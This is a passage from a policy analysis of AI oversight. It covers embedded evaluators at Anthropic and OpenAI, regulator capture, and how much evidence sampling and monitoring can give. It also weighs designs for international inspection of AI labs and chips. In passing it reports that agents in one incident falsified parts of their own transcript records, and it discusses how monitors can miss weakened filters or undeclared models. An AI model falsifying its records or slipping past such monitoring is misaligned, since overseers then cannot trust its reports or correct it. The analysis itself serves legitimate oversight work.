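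The other engagement followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit working on AI safety, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. The team had two METR staff and one researcher from elsewhere, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had planned to spend two days on site but returned twice to clarify questions and fill gaps in their draft, for a total of six days.

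The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Three people splitting the entries and spending ten seconds on each would have needed about 139 eight-hour days apiece, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, for roughly $400,000. They conceded in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

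Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators also lacked direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and could not question the model involved. About 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified part of the record in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Even patient human readers would therefore have had an incomplete picture.

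Neither engagement reveals much about how many problems remained undiscovered, but they suggest that evaluators learn more when they can come back, and that reading the evidence can take more work than getting access to the company.

### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to host an outside review team whether or not other companies did the same. The team would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, Amodei intended such evaluators to check that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers intend. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would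 also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field. The letter sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, control what they publish and have no other significant business with it.
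2. A company should host several organizations and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions, and speak directly to the board.
4. They should have protection against retaliation, including funding that does not depend on pleasing the company.
5. They should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

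On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

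Accenture is an awkward fit for the letter's condition on independence. Much of its business is helping companies and governments use AI, so it gains when they trust the technology. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice as an advantage. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but would prefer public or pooled money in the long run. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves.

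The White House accord calls for less than embedded evaluation, since an external auditor who checked a company's controls once a year might satisfy it. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

California may go beyond voluntary promises. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for organizations that verify AI systems and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems and whether it should define an adequate audit. A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing over uncomfortable findings.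 But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies often do the minimum when they assess themselves only because the law requires it.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI had begun setting out its own terms for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named four areas for them to test and seven principles, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before publication.

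In October, METR published a more ambitious plan for "alignment assessments", broad surveys of how a developer's agents might misbehave and how bad the consequences could plausibly be. METR wanted independent researchers to have roughly the same access as an employee studying the same questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools. It also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

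The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower:

| Organization | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results | One selected run; a separate assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
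| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR's own proposal.

The assessors have been fairly open about the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI will approve the staff Transluce sends, decide on requests for more access and receive the report before publication. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, controls its own conclusions, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The board's Safety and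 Security Committee will get the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which tells readers that information is missing but not what it is.

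Critics focused on whom the assessors could talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to speak to employees and none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would be better off going elsewhere.

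The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, may make staff even more cautious. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. All three saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Its plans for Transluce give that expectation some support, since a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 would have broader access and cover how test results affect release decisions. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, and critics accept that the organizations it chose are credible.

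The programme still has a large gap. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was one of the main jobs Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. OpenAI's assessors could produce excellent research on its models without ever learning whether a manager had overridden a safety procedure.

### Resident inspectors and the risk of capture

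Some regulators have kept staff on company premises for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently in those with more than $500 billion in assets. The rule is stricter in American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

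Unlike the AI evaluators, these inspectors have government backing. Their agencies can order a company to stop what it is doing, and a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report. OpenAI's assessors work under contracts that last weeks or months, and OpenAI decides whether to hire them again.

That hope could lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new evaluator laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they had to be careful if they wanted companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. Both warnings concern incentives, and neither shows that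 an AI evaluator has softened a finding.

Evaluators employed by a government can also defer too much to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, who found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Their pay did not depend on any one bank, so money cannot fully explain this. People who work beside the same colleagues for years may also come to share their assumptions.

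Regulators use several remedies, each with drawbacks. One is a cooling-off period. For a year after leaving their jobs, some senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar one-year rule stops senior auditors from moving straight into top financial posts at a client. For AI, a cooling-off period could discourage evaluators from using an assessment to impress a future employer, but it would also put off applicants in a field with few qualified people.

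Rotating evaluators between companies limits how close they become to the staff, but they must learn each new company's systems. If that takes six weeks, it uses almost a quarter of a six-month assignment. It uses only about 6 percent of a two-year assignment, but the longer stay gives evaluators much more time to form friendships. Rotation also conflicts with secrecy. Anthropic is the obvious next assignment for an evaluator who has spent a year inside OpenAI, but both companies would be uneasy about what that person already knew. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less disruptive safeguard, in which colleagues who do not work at the company periodically review the evaluators' findings.

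Pooled funding looks more promising against the financial side of capture. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that hires evaluators, an idea Anthropic also supports. Some experimental evidence for it comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Economists including Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors were paid from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the funding alone contributed. Smokestack readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

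### Money, people and secrets

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the largest companies. Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan is at least $200 million a year, enough to pay for 500 AI analyses like the one in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, who have to vet them and answer their questions. Much of this work is similar to what a company does when it hires an ordinary employee.

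Qualified people are scarcer. If five leading developers each hosted a team the size of Apollo's for each of GovAI's three areas, they would need 90 full-time evaluators, some with expertise comparable to that of the companies' own senior researchers. METR alone took part in both of the early engagements, has an assignment in OpenAI's new programme and was in talks with Anthropic. If it put all its staff inside companies, it would have to give up other work, such as testing models before release. Demand may eventually draw more people into the profession, but training them will take longer than it takes companies to make commitments.

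Companies also worry that on-site evaluators may learn secrets by overhearing conversations or seeing work unrelated to their assignment. Charnock and colleagues recommend limited permissions, logging, company devices and physical separation from unrelated projects. They also argue that an evaluator with a strict cooling-off period may be less of a risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor. The cooling-off period is a good answer to worries about ordinary staff turnover, but each restriction on access also reduces what evaluators can find by accident.

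Legal risk may be harder to manage. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order the same for an embedded evaluator's notes. The risk is real for OpenAI, which California sued in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A cautious lawyer might advise a company in that position to write less down and show evaluators less of it. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a company that opens its files takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. A law requiring embedded assessment at every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

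### Being present and having evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a useful distinction in its title. An evaluator can work in a company's office for a year and still lack good grounds for calling its models safe.

In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had taken years to develop, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors stationed at the plant had not looked at that part of the reactor.

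AI evaluators face the same problem with far more material. If they read 1,300 randomly chosen transcripts and found no misbehaviour, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.23 percent of all transcripts contain any. If the company's agents had produced a million transcripts, up to about 2,300 could still contain misbehaviour. Even this limited conclusion requires a random sample, complete records and readers who recognize misbehaviour when they see it. The Hugging Face investigators had incomplete records and used AI agents for much of the reading.

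Good evidence therefore depends on details that a promise of "employee-like access" leaves open. Evaluators need to choose the sample themselves, or at least know how the company chose it. They need to know which models and logs exist, including those they aren't allowed to see. They also need to run their own tests on the live system, because a copy the company prepares for them may differ from the version its staff use.

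*Evaluating AI Capabilities*, from the advocacy group Torchbearer Community, argues that even perfectly reliable warnings matter only if somebody has to respond to them. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company may welcome the discovery of a fault it can repair. A finding that a profitable model should not be in use at all would be a much harder test of the arrangement, and neither of the early engagements produced one.

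### The invented case with evaluators on site

Suppose each arrangement below starts on day 0, when the overseer approves model A.

| Arrangement | Evaluators learn of the weaker safeguard | Evaluators learn of model B |
|---|---|---|
| One visit of three weeks | Not during the visit, which ends on day 21 | Not during the visit |
| One visit of six weeks | Probably not, as the visit ends on day 42 | Not during the visit |
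| Four months on selected models, with safety filters outside the scope | Only by accident | By about day 70, if B is one of the selected models |
| Continuous presence, with weekly tests of the filters and a full list of models in internal use | By day 49 | By day 70, or earlier if they can also follow training |

In the third row, the evaluators are on site on both dates but may still miss both events. If they were assigned to study how models behave in training, nobody would have asked them to test the filters on A. They would also not come across B if the company had left it out of the selection and their approved contacts did not mention it.

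The last row shows the fastest detection of the weaker safeguard in any arrangement that does not rely on the developer to classify its own updates correctly. The evaluators might do even better if they received each update before customers did, since they could test the sixth one on day 41 and object before its release. They could also notice an undeclared model, because its name would appear in the systems where staff choose which model to use. Automatic fingerprints of the listed files could not detect such a model.

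People outside the company would still have to wait for the first quarterly report, around day 91, which is 49 days after the safeguard weakened and 21 days after staff began using B. If the evaluators had accepted a ban like Transluce's on publishing results about internal-only models, the report could not include their findings about B. The board might receive those findings, but a regulator would not learn about B until day 140, when it went on sale.

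The agreement could shorten that delay by letting the evaluators notify the regulator directly. If they had to do so within 24 hours, as aircraft manufacturers must for certain failures, the regulator would hear about the safeguard by day 50 and about B by day 71. Companies would probably resist this term more than any other, because evaluators could then bring in the government before managers had a chance to fix the problem or dispute the finding.

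## Proposals for an international agency, and the access states would grant

Even if an embedded evaluator could call the national regulator within a day, every other country would remain uninformed. An international agency could tell them, but only if states gave it enough access to have something to report. Proposals differ widely in how much access they ask states to grant.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of national testing institutes. A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further on hardware. Under its *Article VII*, a new international body would monitor what large clusters of AI chips are doing at all times. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, proposes Whole-Lab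 Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies.

| Design | What inspectors check | How often | Who inspects | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Companies' published policies and test results, later the chips in the largest data centres | No fixed interval | National institutes first, the agency later | Other members stop exporting advanced chips to the country |
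| Article VII | How declared clusters use their chips | Continuously | A new international body | Operators must switch off chips that the body cannot verify |
| Whole-Lab Inspection | Staff messages, work logs, code and records of computing | Continuously | Officials of the rival state | Nothing automatic; the other state can turn to export controls or sabotage |

### An agency that grows out of national testing

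Belfield proposes that each country first write its own rules. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 calculations would submit a risk assessment, and eventually would also need approval before starting. Owners of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymized reports on how much of their hardware was in use. In one method, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation. After training, a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether the developer could release the model.

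The international agency would come in five phases:

1. National institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into common safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

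Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries, whereas this agency would eventually examine companies and data centres itself. The penalty would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not sell advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks the threat would be strong because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

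His plan assumes that AI advances mostly in big jumps every one to two years, not in many small releases, and he argued in 2024 that this would make monitoring a light burden. Anthropic's eight launches in 153 days do not fit that pace. The assumption may still hold for the largest training runs, since one run can produce several models. In that case, the agency could keep up with applications to train but fall far behind on releases.

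Belfield expects the agency to take shape slowly, as the IAEA did. The IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. He also thinks China would probably stay out, because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger at American chip controls and Western fear of espionage. An agency of American allies would then threaten to cut off chips to countries that buy them from other members. This threat would matter least to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. It would also take time to have an effect, since a country cut off today could go on using the chips it already had.

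### Monitoring chips around the clock

Under Article VII, inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was using declared clusters for forbidden work, above all large-scale training. They would not have to judge models. The body could choose from on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, the operator's own declarations, and reruns of declared work at the body's own facility.

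Reruns are the most interesting of these methods because they test a declaration directly. If an operator lies about one in a hundred of its computing jobs and the body reruns jobs chosen at random, 100 reruns give it a 63 percent chance of catching at least one false declaration, and 300 give it a 95 percent chance. If the operator lies about one job in ten, 29 reruns are enough for 95 percent. But to rerun a job, the body needs everything that went into it, including the model's weights and the users' data, which is some of the deepest access of all.

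The draft treaty would let the body limit that exposure by treating sites differently according to their sensitivity for national security, and an accompanying note would confine it to the information it needs. The body could also slow the connections between chips, or cap their speed, so that a cluster could run existing models but not train large new ones. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. In Iran, the IAEA lost track of the uranium, which remained at an unknown location. Under the draft treaty, losing track of the chips would itself be grounds for shutting them down, though the host government would still have to obey the rule.

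Experts disagree about whether chips can be made to report accurately on themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board prefers to start with simpler steps. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computers would check for that notice before granting access. A developer could still avoid this check by renting computers in a country that had not joined the scheme.

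### Inspectors from the rival state

Whole-Lab Inspection proposes relying on inspectors rather than special hardware. They could go anywhere in the building and would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and computing records, roughly what a chief information security officer can see. AI Frontiers argues that this would be easy to set up because companies already log experiments and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

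With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules that chip meters could not. They could look first at the jobs using the most computing power and ask whether AI systems were designing their own successors. They could limit how long agents work without human supervision, or forbid the release of a model whose abilities grew too much during the later stages of training. To find secret projects elsewhere, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the hardware companies declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

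Reading the records would be harder than getting them, as the Hugging Face investigators found. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents to search its files. The company would then control the software doing part of the inspection, but using outside agents would let the rival state's software into the company's systems.

The findings themselves pose a more awkward problem. An inspector who discovers that a filter has stopped working has also discovered a way to misuse the model, and in this design the inspector answers to a rival government. The agreement could require inspectors to tell the company at once and forbid them to send technical details home, but nobody could enforce the second rule, so customers might be safer without the inspection.

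AI Frontiers cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors, who visited each other's nuclear bases for more than two decades, through years of political upheaval. But the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended the treaty behind them in February 2023. If either country refused or withdrew access to its AI companies, AI Frontiers proposes that the other slow it down through export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of suppliers. A year of inspections would be excellent preparation for sabotage, as a government expecting sabotage would know. Iran has already made a similar accusation about nuclear inspections.

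### What older treaties suggest

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, gathered about 60 arms control specialists, young researchers and students for a two-day sprint on its database of past agreements. The database covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Each is coded by whether the inspector is the parties themselves, a body the treaty created, or an existing organization the treaty uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) count 33 treaties behind the 99 mechanisms in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, while a second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), counts 31 in *Who Watches?*.

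In treaties between two states, the states themselves carry out inspections in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, an institution does so in 18 of 38. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference by the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual visits among many states and by the greater credibility of a neutral body's findings.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate of states inspecting each other. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear explosions under the test ban treaty. They conclude that an AI agency should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing power, with visits as a backup.

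The figure is weak evidence. Only 21 of the 99 mechanisms involve institutions. Even if all 21 used remote monitoring, a ratio of eight means that at most nine of the other 78 did, and reclassifying two or three of those would change the ratio considerably. The difference may come from what is monitored rather than who inspects, since institutions tend to watch nuclear material and nuclear tests, which suit cameras and sensors, while pairs of states tend to count missiles. The database also doesn't record whether the checks that treaties provided for caught any violations.

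Andersson Sundén and colleagues list three limits to the comparison between chemical weapons inspections and AI oversight. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge a capability instead of detecting a substance. The 1997 rules for chemical inspections largely still work, whereas AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months by their estimate, and faster by Anthropic's record. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an agency would struggle to keep good inspectors even if it managed to train them.

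The pattern is slightly different for inspections prompted by suspicion. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. States seem to turn to a neutral body when relations are bad. But according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspect is backed by a great power. They propose that an unexplained change in computing activity should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

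Someone would have to set the threshold for the alarm, and that power would be valuable. Another analysis of the Uppsala database scored 128 agreements on inspection authority, compliance burden and the power to contest findings. Authority and burden rose almost together, while the power to contest lagged behind. Multilateral treaties gave their members more room for consultation than bilateral treaties did, but weaker inspection powers.

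These scores count provisions, so they don't show who bears the burden. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild when judged by its provisions, but its inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. An AI agency could repeat this pattern if it gave most members a complaints procedure but let the two countries with the leading developers define violations. A right to contest evidence would also help those two countries. When the Commerce Department had Fable 5 switched off in June, Anthropic could dispute the evidence publicly but had no established procedure for testing it.

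### Why states would refuse, and whether they must

The main argument against continuous international oversight runs as follows:

1. Continuous oversight needs deep access to a developer's systems and records.
2. Deep access exposes commercial and military secrets.
3. States refuse to expose such secrets to rivals.

Each of the three premises is partly wrong, and each error suggests a different remedy. If all three were true, a country with leading developers would not accept continuous oversight from any body that includes its rivals.

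Continuous oversight does not always need deep access. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Their access was shallow, but it was enough because a banned missile had to come out on a truck.

A public AI model has a gate of this kind too, because every customer's request passes through the company's servers. An agency could test the filter on model A every day through ordinary accounts, with no more access than a customer. Suppose it tries 200 forbidden requests a day, and the filter normally stops 99 percent of them but the weakened one stops only 95 percent. If the alarm goes off when six or more get through in a day, the agency would have a 94 percent chance of noticing the change on the first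 day, and would get a false alarm about once every two months. The accounts would have to be anonymous, or the developer could quietly give the agency a stronger filter than everyone else. The agency would also have to protect its test requests, because a tested list of ways to ask for a weapon is dangerous.

So an agency doesn't need deep access to check a safeguard on a public product, but it does to check internal use, which doesn't go through that product. Monitoring only the chips can reveal a large training run, but like counting them, it misses changes to filters and the internal use of a finished model.

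Deep access could expose secrets, a problem that arms control has long partly addressed through managed access, in which the host hides what is not relevant to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. Brazil did something similar in 2004, when it screened its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors to protect the design. After months of dispute, the two sides agreed on an arrangement that let inspectors do their job without fully seeing the machines.

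The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes software equivalents. With confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, the developer and the evaluator agree on a test program. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and each sees only the result. The board warns that this would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount. A second option is a neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together.

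Both methods protect secrets by fixing in advance what the inspector may ask. This suits tests for known dangers much better than searches for unknown problems, such as the monitoring flaws that METR found at Anthropic. Some secrets also cannot be separated from the safety question, for example an unrepaired hole in a filter or the location and size of a military computing cluster. The board notes that even basic facts of this sort can reveal strategic information.

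In the 1990s, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets and helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention by lobbying against them. The convention still has no inspections. Belfield cites this case and Soviet objections to inspections in the early Cold War.

AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are leaking anyway. Engineers change jobs, discuss their breakthroughs on company messaging systems and can be bribed, and AI companies are vulnerable to state hackers, so inspections would sacrifice less secrecy than they appear to. The premise is plausible, but a government that believes a rival is stealing its secrets usually tightens security rather than accepting inspections. Theft is also slower and less complete than standing access to every file, and a company can fix a leak once it finds it.

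Reciprocity is a better reply, because each side gets something for what it gives up. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, with the IAEA checking as well. But both had already stopped competing for a bomb, which made openness easier. The 1987 missile treaty was between enemies, but it covered weapons that both had agreed to destroy. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to open to inspection the part of their economies in which each most wants to win.

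The remaining option does not involve the rival. National inspectors would go inside the companies, and the international agency would audit the inspectors. Aviation is supervised this way, and the known fault is that the agency sees a country's procedures but not its products. An AI agency could partly correct this with a test that is hard to run in aviation. It could give each national authority a model in which it had secretly weakened a safeguard, and measure how long the authority took to notice. The test would expose no company's secrets. It would show competence but not willingness to report, since an authority that found the planted weakness in two days might still keep quiet about a real one in its country's most valuable company.

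The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that Chinese inspectors will read OpenAI's files, or that American inspectors will read DeepSeek's. It does not rule out outside tests of public models, declarations of large training runs or audited national inspectors. The states most likely to accept these measures soon are those with few secrets to protect, and an agency limited to those states would oversee very little frontier development.

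### What follows a finding

In Wasil's cases, enforcement after detection depended on other states. In Iran the system worked for a while. Whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, the IAEA confirmed it and reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions led to negotiations. The resulting 2015 agreement gave inspectors extensive access in return for lifting the sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its own sanctions, although its main complaint was not that Iran had broken the agreement.

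Syria's case went differently. The chemical weapons inspectorate found that Syria had broken the convention, and in 2021 the organization's members suspended its privileges. Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, blocked anything stronger. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the inspectorate opened no official investigation.

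In these cases, the consequences depended less on the quality of the evidence than on who the violator's allies were and whether it was itself a great power. That bodes poorly for AI, because both of the leading countries hold a veto. Findings were still useful, since sanctions on Iran needed evidence that other governments would believe. Wasil argues that inspectors gave the world information it could not have got otherwise. He also suggests judging an agreement by how much time it gains, since compliance changes as governments do.

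The designs for AI are meant to avoid the Security Council. Belfield's chip ban needs only the exporting countries' cooperation, and Article VII's switch-off rule applies without a vote. Neither design provides a way to deal with a country that makes its own chips and refuses to switch them off. Against such a country, all of the proposals depend on pressure from one state on another, which Whole-Lab Inspection relies on from the start.

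### Where governments stand

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between them, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

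Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its curbs on chip technology days before, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

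None of this gives either side access to the other's developers. Each government decides for itself when an event triggers the incident channel, and the channel's details were still unsettled at the time of the summit. The channel could still matter, because a state that receives a warning within hours can protect its own networks without any right to inspect the source.

Other governments want more. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier AI, which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed. They asked for compulsory testing before release, qualified outside evaluators with sufficient access, and a possible new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Norway's prime minister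 compared that body to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The call is not binding and names no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

Britain, France and Japan signed a second text in Paris on 9 November, with six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google, Meta or xAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in the Dutch government's copy, commits the signatories to strict safety standards across a model's lifecycle, under national authorities and with independent evaluation. Developers also promise to be able to shut models down during training and internal use, so the declaration covers the period before release. But they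 promise to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI's November terms for its assessors would already comply. The signatories made no commitment to an international body beyond exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first global assessment in July 2026, but it has no inspectors. Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the Norwegian and Finnish call. Accascina complains that the UN studies the effects of AI but has nobody who can examine a laboratory's work. He proposes a small evaluation unit, built from facilities the UN already has, which would invite companies to give it the access they already give the British and American institutes. The unit would not need a treaty, and companies could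 refuse. He points out that an agreement on nuclear inspection looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks a new agency is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already hold them to account under existing laws (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). The powers the Commission has had since August support his point about timing. Enforcing existing laws would reach companies that sell in Europe or operate in the United States, but would do little about other developers.

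### The invented case, passed from hand to hand

Suppose, as in the European example, that model B needs its own training run starting on day 14. The three designs would then differ sharply:

| Design | When inspectors learn of the weaker safeguard | When inspectors learn of model B |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | When a national institute next tests model A | Before day 14, if the national regulator passes on the developer's application |
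| Article VII | Never, since the chips do the same work | Within days of day 14 |
| Whole-Lab Inspection | As early as day 42, if somebody reads the right record | By day 14 |

Whole-Lab Inspection is the fastest on both counts, and it would let a foreign government learn of the hole in the filter, possibly before the developer's own regulator did.

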